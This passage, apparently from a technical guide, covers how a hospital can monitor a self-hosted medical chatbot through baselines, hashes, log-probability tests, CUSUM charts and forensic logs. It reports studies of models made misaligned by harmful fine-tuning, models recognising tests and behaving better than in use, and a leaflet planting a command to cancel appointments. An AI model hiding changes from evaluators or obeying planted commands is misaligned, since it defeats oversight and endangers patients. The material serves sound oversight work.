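Kaplan then deliberately changed the models by training each version on answers to the same 6,000 medical questions, with the share of subtly harmful answers ranging from none to all. The table compares each version with one trained only on correct answers. Its last two rows show how often Qwen gave harmful answers to medical questions that weren't in the training data.

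| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest drift, Qwen with reasoning on (points) | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Self-interest drift, Qwen with reasoning off (points) | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

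At 75% harmful data, the model drifted by 1.2 points with reasoning on, which was within the noise. The same weights drifted by 30.4 points with reasoning off. Llama, which doesn't reason before answering, drifted by 18.6 points at the same share of harmful data.

An operator could expose such a fault without changing the weights. Suppose the hospital's model had this fault, and an engineer switched off reasoning during a busy week to shorten waiting times. The rate of harmful answers to medical questions could rise from 2% to 42%, and a baseline taken only with reasoning on would not have revealed the fault. In Qwen the switch is a setting in the chat template, where a reviewer could easily overlook it. The hospital should record the reasoning setting and the limit on reasoning length, and test the model with reasoning both on and off.

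The limit on reasoning length seems to matter mainly when it is very short. In a separate run at 75% harmful data, 256 tokens of reasoning (a few sentences) reduced the drift from 21 points to 5. It isn't clear why reasoning helps. The training examples contained none, so the training may mostly have changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also bring back the effect of the model's original safety training. Fewer than 2% of Qwen's replies paired misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer, so it was rarely hiding bad intentions behind good answers.

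The study covers only two small models, three dispositions and damage that Kaplan caused deliberately, and most versions come from a single training run. Kaplan also compared the reasoning-on versions across different servers. When a reply ran out of tokens, Kaplan discarded it and asked again, which probably hid some of the drift. These flaws make the small reasoning-on figures uncertain, but they can hardly explain a gap of 29 points. It remains unknown whether reasoning hides as much drift in larger models, or after ordinary fine-tuning on a hospital's own data.

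### What a single pass hides

Asking each question once and reporting only the average can conceal questions on which the model often fails. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The paper used those answers to estimate the chance that a model would get all four questions in a family right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

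The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their chance of 16 correct answers averaged 85.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91.2% to 63.0%. If errors were completely random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time. The best models did better because their errors clustered on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six tries.

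The difficult wording was often close to an easy one. Among the 12 best models, when a family had any failures, usually only one of its four questions failed. A baseline with one wording per question could easily miss that failure. Repeating each wording also helps. If the model gives a bad answer to a stem one time in ten, a single try has a 90% chance of missing it, while asking six paraphrases twice each has a 28% chance.

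Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models had already failed, and most of the wrong answers involved misreading images, so the size of the gap doesn't carry over to a hospital's text replies. But the reason for the gap applies to any average, so the hospital should keep the results for each stem and look at the worst ones as well as the overall rate.

### A baseline for the hospital

The hospital should choose dispositions by the harm that a change in them could cause. Five would cover most of what its model does.

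| Disposition | Aligned behavior | Example of a stem |
|---|---|---|
| Care with doses | Gives the dose in the hospital's drug guide, or refers the patient to a pharmacist | A patient who missed a dose asks about taking two |
| Recognizing emergencies | Sends a patient with danger signs to emergency care | A question about a bill ends with a mention of chest pain |
| Limits on booking | Books only for the patient in the conversation, and only with consent | A neighbor asks to move someone else's appointment |
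| Refusing misuse | Declines to help and suggests a legitimate route | A patient wants a false letter to obtain opioids |
| Ignoring planted commands | Treats commands in retrieved documents as text | A leaflet contains an order to cancel all appointments |

A baseline needs a separate result for each disposition, because a combined score can hide a large change in one of them. In a preliminary test, Kaplan combined seven dispositions into one score. After training on harmful advice, that score fell by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise, although the score for self-interest alone fell by about 18 points.

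A pharmacist or doctor should approve the aligned answer to each stem and drop any stem on which reasonable colleagues would disagree. Some stems should be hard enough that the model sometimes fails, because if it gets everything right, staff can't detect an improvement and may miss a small decline. For the booking stems, the model should use a dummy copy of the tool so that staff can check what the model does as well as what it writes. Kaplan cites research in which extra safety training made a model look aligned in chat while it still misbehaved as an agent.

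The number of stems depends on how small a change the hospital wants to detect. It could start with 30 per disposition. If the minimum detectable drift is then 8 points and the hospital wants 5, it needs 30 × (8/5)² ≈ 77 stems, or 80 to be safe. With six paraphrases and two samples each, that comes to 960 replies per disposition and 4,800 across all five dispositions. Testing with reasoning both on and off doubles this to 9,600, about half a day's traffic. A target of 2.5 points would take more than 300 stems per disposition. The hospital could still run that many tests, but clinicians would have to agree on some 1,500 answers.

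Even this baseline can't measure very rare failures. To tell a rate of 1 in 10,000 from 2 in 10,000 with the same 80% reliability, the hospital would need about 235,000 replies (12 days of traffic) from each version and a judge that made no mistakes. The stems can reveal such a change only indirectly, if whatever makes rare errors more common also makes the model worse on hard questions. Checks based on log probabilities, which the next section covers, can partly make up for this limit.

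Except in the extra run with reasoning off, the settings should match those used with patients, including the temperature, system prompt, adapter and token limit. Temperature 0 would reduce the noise, as Larsen's tests showed, but no patient receives replies at that setting, and the unlikely wordings it rules out may be the harmful ones. Staff should also freeze the retrieved documents, or the effect of a new leaflet could look like a change in the model. They should separately count replies that run out of tokens, because fine-tuning made these much more common in Kaplan's tests.

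The hospital should use its own fine-tuned configuration as the reference. If it compared its live system with the publisher's original model, it could mistake an effect of its own training for a new fault. When Kaplan trained Llama only on correct medical advice, the trained model's refusal rate for harmful requests was 19 points lower than the original model's. The section on finding the cause covers why narrow training has such wide effects.

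### When to repeat it

The hospital should repeat the baseline before any configuration change reaches patients, and again when an incident begins. It should also run the baseline on a regular schedule to catch unrecorded changes. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists the best monitoring frequency as an open question. A weekly run seems reasonable for the hospital, given its volume of traffic and how little computing each run needs.

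Weekly runs will produce false alarms. Testing five dispositions a week makes 260 comparisons a year, and at a 5% error rate about 13 of them will falsely indicate a change. Staff can check an alarm by rerunning the old and new configurations side by side on the same server. They need fresh answers from both because, if the original baseline happened to be unusually good, every later run would look worse. The hospital can do this as long as it keeps its old weights and settings.

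If staff act only when the second comparison shows a change in the same direction as the first, they should get about one false alarm every three years, but they will miss more real changes. Both comparisons would detect a drift exactly at the detection limit only 64% of the time. For a disposition where a change could be dangerous, such as care with doses, the first alarm is reason enough to start reading replies.

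The hospital shouldn't replace its reference after every update. Suppose five updates each lower the model's score by 3 points. A test that reliably detects only drops of 5 points or more may pass all five, although the total decline is 15 points. Comparing each update with both the first and the most recent approved versions would reveal the decline.

### Models that recognize a test

Any baseline may mislead, because a model may recognize the test and behave better than it does with patients. Models can often tell tests from real conversations. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to sort records of the two. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In a similar test of 37 open-weight models, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues,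 2026) found that the best reached 71% and 13 did no better than chance. A model may also detect tests better than its answers show. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found an internal distinction between tests and real use in six open-weight models, the smallest with 7 billion parameters.

A model that recognizes a test doesn't necessarily behave differently than it would if it believed the situation was real. When Nayan and colleagues told 35 models that a grader would assess their response, compliance with harmful requests fell from 18.0% to 13.2%. It fell slightly more, to 12.2%, when they told the models that the situation was real. Both statements seem to have made the models more cautious, so the effect isn't specific to tests.

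Comparing test results from before and after an update partly corrects for a model behaving better when it notices a test. If the model behaves 5 points better on tests than in normal use, both before and after the update, the 5 points cancel. They won't cancel if the update changes how often the model notices the test. In Kaplan's experiments, Qwen's reasoning mentioned being tested on 11% to 15% of questions in most versions, but on 34% after training on risky financial advice. The most test-like stems drifted no less than the others, which suggests that recognition didn't distort the results much. This is reassuring about detecting accidental damage, but it is little evidence that the comparison would catch a model that deliberately hides a change.

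The hospital can make its tests harder to recognize by building them from its large supply of real messages. It could remove patients' details from a random selection and use those messages as stems. Each month, it could replace some stems and run the archived configuration on the new ones too. Kaplan suggests drawing questions from real use as a defense but didn't test the idea. Another option is to read the model's internal activations, as described in the section on finding the cause.

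### Judges that make mistakes

The other objection is that the judge, the model that labels the replies, is itself unreliable. For a comparison this matters less than it seems. Let p be the true share of aligned replies. Suppose the judge labels a proportion t of the aligned replies as aligned, and wrongly does the same for a proportion f of the misaligned ones. Then:

measured share = f + (t − f) × p

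measured drift = (t − f) × true drift

The standalone f term cancels in the subtraction, so if the judge's error rates stay constant and the true drift is zero, the measured drift is zero on average. But a real drift will look smaller than it is. Kaplan's judge of medical advice caught only 77% of known harmful answers and wrongly flagged none of the correct ones. The measured gap of 40 points between reasoning on and off would therefore correspond to a true gap of about 52.

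The judge's bias cancels only if it affects both versions equally. If an update makes replies longer, a judge that favors long replies will favor the new version. The judge must also stay the same. A hosted judge might change without notice, so the hospital should run its own and record the judge's configuration with the baseline. To check whether the judge's errors have shifted, a nurse can label a sample of replies from both versions without knowing which is which.

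Cancellation can't correct for a type of error that the judge never detects. If the judge can't recognize a wrong dose of methotrexate, it will label advice to take the drug daily as safe both before and after an update. For that kind of reply t and f are equal, so the measured drift is zero even if the dangerous advice has become ten times as common. More stems won't fix this, but the hospital has kept every reply, so it can score both versions again with a judge that recognizes the wrong dose.

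## Drift

Drift is a lasting change in a system's behavior relative to its baseline, whatever the cause. A system that uses a self-hosted model can drift even though the model's weights stay the same until somebody replaces them, because its behavior also depends on the rest of the configuration and on what patients ask. Patients may get different replies in June than in March, and more of those replies may be harmful. A reply that was correct in March may also be wrong by June.

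### Four kinds of drift

| What changed | Example at the hospital | Check most likely to reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A stored file | Someone deletes the line about doses from the system prompt | File hashes |
| The serving stack (inference engine, drivers, hardware) | An engine update mishandles long prompts | Log-probability tracking or border inputs |
| Inputs or stored state | Flu season brings more questions about children's doses, or a wrong allergy note stays in memory | Live traffic gets worse while the fixed baseline stays the same |
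| Standards in the world | The regulator lowers the maximum dose of a painkiller | A person who reads new rules and updates the approved answers |

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes drift that a team can't trace to any visible weight update. Self-hosting rules out one source, a hosting company that silently changes its model. Drift can still occur if users start sending different inputs or if prompts grow so long that output quality falls. The hospital's memory feature could lengthen prompts as notes from earlier conversations pile up. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, adds changes in retrieved documents, tools and user feedback as sources.

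If patients get harmful replies more often but the baseline questions still give the same results, the cause is probably the patients' messages, the documents or the memory. Staff can then rerun this week's messages with January's documents and an empty memory. If harmful replies become rarer, a document or a stored note is probably responsible. If they don't, patients are probably asking harder questions.

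A statistical test can also show whether the messages themselves have changed. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) compare two collections of text by features such as sentiment and vocabulary variety. For each feature, they use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They used this method to tell models apart by their outputs, but the hospital could use it to compare patients' messages from March and June.

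None of these comparisons detects a change in standards, such as the new painkiller limit. After a pharmacist corrects the approved answers, the hospital can rescore its stored baseline replies, without running the model, to see how many are now wrong.

### File hashes

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, which is 64 characters for the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. The hospital can record the hashes of its weights, adapter, tokenizer, chat template, system prompt and sampling settings when it approves a configuration, then recompute them every night and at every restart. Hashing 18 gigabytes of weights takes about a minute.

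The hospital should keep the reference hashes on a machine that the people who edit the configuration can't write to. Otherwise someone who changes the system prompt can also update its reference hash to match. The engine should also log the hash of each file as it loads it, because the file on disk may not be the one in use. If an engineer replaces the adapter while the engine is running, the old adapter stays in memory until the next restart. Many systems assemble the prompt from several pieces while they run, so the hospital should hash the assembled instructions too, leaving out the parts that vary by patient.

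A hash check detects that a file has changed, but not by how much. Correcting a typo and deleting the line about doses both produce a new hash, so somebody has to compare the two versions to learn which happened.

Hashes work less well for the serving stack. The hospital can hash the engine's program files to catch unapproved updates, but most updates are deliberate, and for those a new hash shows only that the software has changed. Drivers, graphics processors and the number of simultaneous requests can also affect the model's arithmetic without changing its files.

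Engine faults often produce no error message. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) found that over 35% of the bugs it examined in five engines showed up as something other than a crash. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one in vLLM that lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 model on a standard benchmark by nearly 30%. The engine had misapplied sliding-window attention, a technique that limits how much earlier text some layers of the network use. In one example, the model was given the same prompt in both programs and calculated the cost of a sandwich order as $29 in the reference software and $100 in vLLM. Developers spent months on wrong explanations. A hash check of Gemma's weights would not have detected the fault, because the weights were intact.

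Gu and colleagues also studied 70 resolved reports of silent errors in vLLM and another popular engine, SGLang. The causes were spread fairly evenly, with 31% in the engines' general code, 26% in their implementations of particular models, 25% in low-level routines for the graphics processor and 19% in numerical precision. An operator therefore needs to test what the whole stack computes, not just watch one component.

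### Tracking log probabilities

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes an inexpensive test for drift. The tester sends the model the single letter "x", requests one token in reply, and records the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. The prompt doesn't have to relate to the change being tested for, because fine-tuning or quantization usually alters weights throughout the network, which slightly shifts the probabilities for almost any prompt.

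Simply checking whether the numbers are identical would cause constant false alarms. An engine processes several requests together, and the other requests in the batch affect the rounding, so the log probabilities vary a little even when nothing has changed. The researchers therefore repeat the request N times before and N times after a possible change, with N = 10 in their experiments. They average the log probability of each token i over the requests and calculate

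S = (1/n) · Σᵢ | average before(i) − average after(i) |

where n is the number of different tokens that appear in the results. If a token is missing from one of the returned lists, they give it the lowest log probability on that list. Suppose there are three tokens, with averages of −0.50, −1.60 and −2.90 before an engine update and −0.56, −1.48 and −2.96 after it. The differences are 0.06, 0.12 and 0.06, so S is 0.08.

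A permutation test shows whether 0.08 is more than noise. If the update had no effect, the labels "before" and "after" would be arbitrary. The computer pools all 20 results, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of 10 and recalculates S. The p-value is the share of splits with an S at least as large as the real one. If 4 splits in 1,000 reach 0.08, the p-value is 0.004 and the update very probably changed the probabilities.

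Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned some versions, removed weights from others and added random noise to the rest. The table compares the method with two others. AUC is the chance that a test scores a randomly chosen changed model higher than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

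| Method | AUC | Tokens per test | Yearly cost of hourly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 48 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | about 220,000 | $332 |
| Comparing 50-token replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | about 49,000 | $146 |

The costs assume the prices of GPT-4.1, a hosted model. A self-hosting operator doesn't pay those prices, but can run a 48-token test every hour on every server without slowing replies to patients. Log-probability tracking's lead in accuracy over the algebra questions is uncertain, because the 95% intervals for the two AUC values overlap. Its advantage is clearer for very small changes. It reliably detected the removal of one weight in 1,024, while the algebra test did so only when one in 16 was removed, and the reply comparison only when half were.

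All three methods had trouble with adapter fine-tuning, the kind the hospital uses. An adapter can change each weight matrix in only a few directions, eight in these experiments, and the resulting change is much smaller than one from training all the weights. In the smallest model, 256 steps of adapter training moved the weights about as far as a single step of full training. The weakness may be less serious in practice, because the researchers used the same learning rate for both kinds of training, while operators often train adapters at rates around a hundred times higher. A self-hosting operator can also hash the adapter file, which will reveal any change to it.

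The test misses some changes. The log probabilities describe the model's output at temperature 1, so raising the hospital's temperature from 0.7 to 1.2 would leave S unchanged. A setting that only makes replies end sooner might not affect the first token. A one-letter prompt could also miss a fault like the one in Gemma, which affected how the model used earlier text. The hospital should send its "x" as a patient's message, with the usual system prompt and chat template, and add a few probes that match the length of its longest real conversations.

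Hourly testing also requires a strict threshold, because the usual 5% level would produce about 438 false alarms a year. When Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 hosted models for over four months, they reported a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They still found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. None of the four providers they contacted confirmed a change. An organization that uses an open-weight model through a hosting company could run the same test if the company returns log probabilities.

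### Border inputs

Many hosting companies don't return log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect small changes in a model from its output tokens alone. The method uses border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are tied, or nearly tied, as the most likely reply.

The explanation follows from the temperature formula. If one token's score is d points above another's, and no other token matters, the engine picks the first with probability

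P = 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T))

When two tokens are exactly tied, d is 0 and each appears half the time at any temperature. Suppose a tiny change to the weights raises d to 0.01.

| Temperature | Probability of the leading token after the change |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 0.01 | 73.1% |
| 0.001 | 99.995% |

Detecting the difference reliably would take about 300,000 replies at temperature 1 but only a handful at 0.001, where one of the two tokens practically disappears. With an ordinary prompt, where the gap between the tokens might be 2 points, the same token appears every time at low temperature, both before and after the change, so the test misses the change.

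The researchers prove this contrast using a signal-to-noise ratio, which determines how well the best possible test can perform when changes are small. For two tokens it reduces to

SNR² = P · (1 − P) · (Δ / T)²

where Δ is the change in the gap. At a tie P(1 − P) stays at 1/4 while 1/T² grows without limit, so the ratio goes to infinity as the temperature approaches zero. Without a tie, P(1 − P) shrinks faster than 1/T² grows, and the ratio goes to zero.

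Exact ties should almost never happen, but limited numerical precision and small variations between runs make them fairly common. To find some, the researchers sent each model 20,000 short random prompts, three times each at temperature 0, and kept those that produced more than one answer, which were between 105 and 1,182 per model. The test uses five of these border inputs, draws three replies to each and compares them with 50 replies recorded earlier. It needs several inputs because three draws from an unchanged tie agree a quarter of the time by chance, but this would happen for all five inputs in only about one test in 1,000.

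This test reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year, while the closest competing test that uses only output tokens reached 0.88 for $67. It also detected a single step of fine-tuning fairly well, with an AUC of 0.87. In a 23-day trial on 53 hosted models, it flagged eight lasting changes. The hosting company Together AI had announced one of them, a redirect of requests from one Mistral model to another.

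Border inputs are useful even though the hospital can read log probabilities, because they also test which tokens the engine chooses. The engine picks each token after computing the probabilities, and a fault in that step may leave the recorded log probabilities correct. Border inputs depend on the exact model, so the hospital has to search for new ones after each approved change. If its engine is set up to give identical results every time, ties always break the same way and border inputs disappear. The hospital can then check whether log probabilities match exactly.

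### Why a change may be harmless

These tests are sensitive enough to react to harmless changes. An engine update that only changes the order of some additions may shift the log probabilities enough to raise an alarm, although no patient would notice a difference. Neither S nor its p-value measures harm, so an adapter trained on dangerous advice might produce a smaller S than a harmless quantization.

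*RADE* (2026) proposes a measure closer to what users experience. It sorts each response by outcome, such as answering, declining, passing the case to a person or authorizing an action. The drift between two versions is the share of test requests on which the outcome differs. *RADE* notes that a nonzero value isn't itself a failure, because the new version may be better, but that the comparison identifies requests somebody should inspect. If both versions answer a dosing question, the measure can't detect a wrong dose in either answer.

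At temperature 0.7, the measure also needs a null test like the baseline's. If the model refers a question to a pharmacist 30% of the time, two runs of the same version will disagree on it 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), so only disagreement above that rate suggests a change.

A known change can also do harm. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding tool in March and April 2026. The company lowered the default reasoning effort, introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of replies. The line had passed several weeks of internal testing, but after users complained, broader tests showed that it lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%, and Anthropic removed it. The inference service was unaffected, so a log-probability test of it would not have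 detected the changes. A hash of the system prompt would have matched the approved version.

When a hash or log-probability test raises an alarm, staff should therefore first check whether someone planned the change. They should then run the behavioral baseline on the old and new configurations side by side, as Kaplan's instrument does, to see whether the model has become worse. If nobody planned the change, the hospital should return to the old configuration while it waits for the results.

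### Watching a rate over time

Some drift is visible only in service, as a slow rise in the number of harmful replies. Suppose staff confirm an average of two a day, which is the rate the hospital tolerates, and want to know soon if the average rises to four. A single day's count is weak evidence of a rise, because with a true average of two, 14% of days will have four or more by chance.

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up evidence across days. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954. Each day's value is

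S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

Here S_t is the chart's value (unrelated to the S of the log-probability test), x_t is the number of harmful replies confirmed on day t, and k is an allowance that staff subtract each day. The chart raises an alarm when S_t reaches a threshold h. Because S_t can't fall below zero, a long run of good days can't push it so low that it hides a later rise.

The best k depends on the two rates to be told apart. If harmful replies occur independently, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution. The logarithm of the ratio between the probability of x replies at an average of four and at an average of two is

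ln [P(x at 4) / P(x at 2)] = x · ln(4/2) − (4 − 2) = x · ln 2 − 2

Dividing by ln 2 gives x − 2/ln 2, so k = 2/ln 2 ≈ 2.89. A day with three or more harmful replies is evidence for the higher rate and raises the chart, and a day with two or fewer lowers it.

In the invented series below, the average rises from two to four on day 6, and the threshold is 6.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
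|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| S_t | 0 | 0 | 1.11 | 0.22 | 0 | 2.11 | 2.22 | 5.33 | 4.44 | 6.55 |

The four replies on day 3 raise the chart briefly, and two ordinary days bring it back to zero. After day 6 the high counts accumulate faster than the allowance removes them. The alarm comes on day 10, the fifth day of the higher rate, even though day 9 looked normal.

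A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) describes the general problem as declaring a change as fast as possible while rarely crying wolf. Approximate figures for the hospital's chart are:

| Threshold h | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after the rate doubles | Extra harmful replies before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
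| 4 | 3 months | 4 days | 9 |
| 6 | 1 year | 6 days | 12 |
| 8 | 4 years | 8 days | 16 |

Raising the threshold by one point roughly doubles the time between false alarms and adds about 0.9 days of delay. That is worthwhile for mild errors. For serious errors, the hospital might accept a false alarm every three months, because an investigation does less harm than three more patient injuries.

The chart with a threshold of 6 gives fewer false alarms than a limit on single days and detects the doubling sooner. If staff instead raised an alarm on any day with seven or more harmful replies, they would get a false alarm about every seven months and take nine days on average to notice the doubling. Neither method is meant for lethal advice, where a single case is already an incident.

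The figures depend on assumptions that can fail. One outdated leaflet may cause five bad replies in a day, and such clusters produce extra false alarms. A wrong assumption can also delay an alarm. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* used CUSUM charts to detect the point in a reply at which a model starts making things up. A chart based on the wrong distribution took 41 tokens to raise an alarm, while one that learned from data took 11 to 13 tokens for the cases it caught.

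The daily counts must also be comparable. If a second nurse starts reading replies, staff will confirm more harmful ones even though the model hasn't changed. If the guard model becomes less sensitive, they will confirm fewer, and the count may stay low while patients come to harm. Recording how many replies people read and how many the guard model flagged makes both problems visible.

Operators can apply the same method to labels they already collect. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) ran the Page-Hinkley test, a close relative of CUSUM, on records of whether stored customer-service answers were correct. The test raised no false alarm for the brand whose rate of correct answers was stable. The study covered only two brands and used past data, so it is weak evidence about how often such a chart would mislead a hospital.

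### Changes to Grok's instructions

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, drifted at least three times in 2025 because its instructions changed. In February, users noticed an instruction in its system prompt, which xAI makes public, to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Fortune (2025) reports that a senior xAI engineer blamed an employee and that the company removed the line after people pointed it out.

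On May 14, someone changed Grok's prompt without authorization, and Grok began to post about "white genocide" in South Africa. According to xAI's statement, quoted by IT-Online, the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the person got around xAI's review process. xAI promised stricter checks on prompt changes and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

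On July 7, an update to code upstream of Grok restored a set of old instructions and stayed live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, also points to a deliberate edit over the July 4 weekend, when xAI told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect".

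On a self-hosted system, a hash of the prompt file would have revealed the February and May changes at the next check, if the alarm went to someone other than the person who made the edit. A nightly check would leave up to a day of bad replies, so the hospital should also check the prompt every few minutes. The same hash could have missed the old instructions in July, because they came through code. A hash of the assembled instructions would have caught them, and log-probability tracking through the full pipeline probably would have too, if the test message triggered the faulty code. Neither check would have flagged the deliberate edit, because xAI had approved it. Only a behavioral baseline run before the release could have shown its effect.

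### Anthropic's serving bugs

In August and September 2025, three separate faults in Anthropic's serving systems degraded the replies of its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the longest lasted from August 5 to September 4, and detailed user reports helped identify the bugs. The faults in the table are taken from InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The last column applies the checks above to a self-hosted system with the same fault.

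| Fault | Who was affected | Check for a self-hosted system |
|---|---|---|
| A routing error related to the context window | 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on August 31 | Hashes of each server's settings, and log-probability tracking on each server separately |
| A wrong setting that corrupted output during token generation | Opus 4 and 4.1 for about four days, Sonnet 4 for about nine | A hash of the settings, if they are in a file |
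| A compiler bug in the step that selects the most likely tokens | Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks | Border inputs, run under normal load |

Testing each server separately makes the routing error easier to detect. If 1% of requests go to a faulty server and the hospital sends ten test requests through the common entrance, there is a 90% chance that none will reach it. If 16% of requests go there, at least one test request will probably reach it, but its effect on the average may be too small to notice. Ten requests sent directly to the faulty server would all show the difference.

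The compiler bug is harder to detect. An engine may record log probabilities before it selects the candidates for the next token, in which case they would look normal. Border inputs would reveal the fault only if it affected some of the test requests. The hospital could add prompts that the model always answers with the same first word at temperature 0, because a different word would be a clear sign of trouble.

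According to Anthropic's report, quoted in Willison (2025), the company's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited when engineers could read users' conversations, which made the faulty replies harder to examine. A hospital faces the same conflict between privacy and investigation over medical messages, and it has fewer expert users to report faults. It should decide before an incident who may read the affected conversations, and under what conditions.

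## Forensic logs

An operator can investigate harmful behavior only if a record of it exists. A forensic log lets someone who wasn't involved, such as an outside pharmacist, a court's expert or an engineer who joined the hospital last week, reconstruct what a model received, produced and did. It also shows whether anyone has since altered the record. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts investigating past incidents as one of three parts of oversight, along with auditing models before release and monitoring them in use.

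Debugging logs help engineers find software faults. They contain whatever the programmer thought useful, and many systems overwrite them within days. Performance monitoring records totals and averages, such as the median waiting time. Both could look normal on the day the model generated advice for a patient with arthritis to take methotrexate daily, because the engine didn't crash and the reply took the usual few seconds.

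A saved chat history contains the patient's message and the reply, but it leaves out the system prompt, the leaflet and the memory notes that the system added to the message. If a filter or a nurse changed the reply, the history may show only the changed version. Someone unfamiliar with the system could see that the advice was wrong but not where the error came from.

### Why the prompt can't replace the output

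Suppose the hospital stores every prompt and discards the replies, planning to regenerate them if needed. A rerun would almost certainly give a different reply. If the tokens in a 250-token reply had an average log probability of −0.2, the chance of drawing exactly that reply again is

exp(−0.2 × 250) = exp(−50) ≈ 2 × 10⁻²²

Storing the random seed helps a great deal in reproducing a reply but doesn't guarantee an exact match. If rounding differences change the choice of token once in 1,000 tokens, 22% of 250-token replies will diverge from the original, and everything after the first changed token may differ. An engine set up to give identical results avoids this problem as long as the hospital keeps the same engine version and hardware. The raw output takes up little space, so there is no good reason to rely on regenerating it instead of storing it.

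### One reply on record

The table shows what a forensic log could hold for the methotrexate reply.

| Field | Example | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | Record 1,482,207; March 14, 09:12:31 UTC | The order of events, and whether a record is missing |
| Identity | Patient pseudonym, conversation number, the software account that made the request | Whom to phone |
| Full prompt | 3,912 token numbers and their text, including system prompt and memory notes | Exactly what the model received |
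| Retrieved documents | Methotrexate leaflet, version 7, with its hash and the passages used | Whether the source was wrong |
| Raw output | 436 tokens of reasoning, 252 of reply, and the reason the engine stopped | What the model wrote before any filter |
| Delivered text | The reply as the patient saw it | Whether anything changed on the way |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, token limit, seed | How the engine chose the words |
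| Configuration hashes | Weights, adapter, tokenizer, chat template, system prompt, engine | Which version of each part was running |
| Server | Machine 2, driver version, number of simultaneous requests | Whether one machine is at fault |
| Tool calls | A booking request with its arguments, and the booking system's answer | What the model did as well as wrote |
| Guard-model scores | 0.31, where the filter blocks at 0.5, with the guard model's version | Why nothing stopped the reply |
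| Log probabilities | One for each output token | Whether "daily" was a likely word or a fluke |

This record narrows the search. If version 7 of the leaflet says "once a week", the system retrieved the right document and the model's reply contradicted it. The guard model processed the reply but misclassified it, so the filter was working but not sensitive enough. The log stores token numbers as well as text because different token sequences can spell the same words, and an exact replay, described in the section on finding the cause, needs the original sequence.

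CoSAI lists 12 attributes for monitoring and incident response: time, identity, prompt, output, model name or version, token count, response time, retrieved documents, tool calls, a confidence score, drift measurements and a session number. These would suit a company that rents a model, but an operator who holds the weights can record more. The list omits sampling settings, the seed, token IDs, guard-model scores and the hashes of individual parts, and it reduces log probabilities to a single confidence score. The framework asks elsewhere for the system prompt and "any other parameters", but an engineer who built a log from the list alone would leave them out.

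The individual hashes matter because different faults can look alike from outside. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) points out that a hidden instruction in the weights, in stored memory or in the surrounding software can produce the same sequence of tool calls, but each leaves different evidence.

The system should write each record before it sends the reply. If it crashes after sending the reply but before writing the record, a patient has advice that the hospital can't trace. Writing first means a full disk could stop the service, so each server needs spare local storage to hold records until the main log recovers.

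### Showing that nobody altered the record

People with a reason to change a log often have access to it. Hash chaining makes any edits visible. Each record gets a hash that also covers the hash before it:

hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁ ‖ recordₙ)

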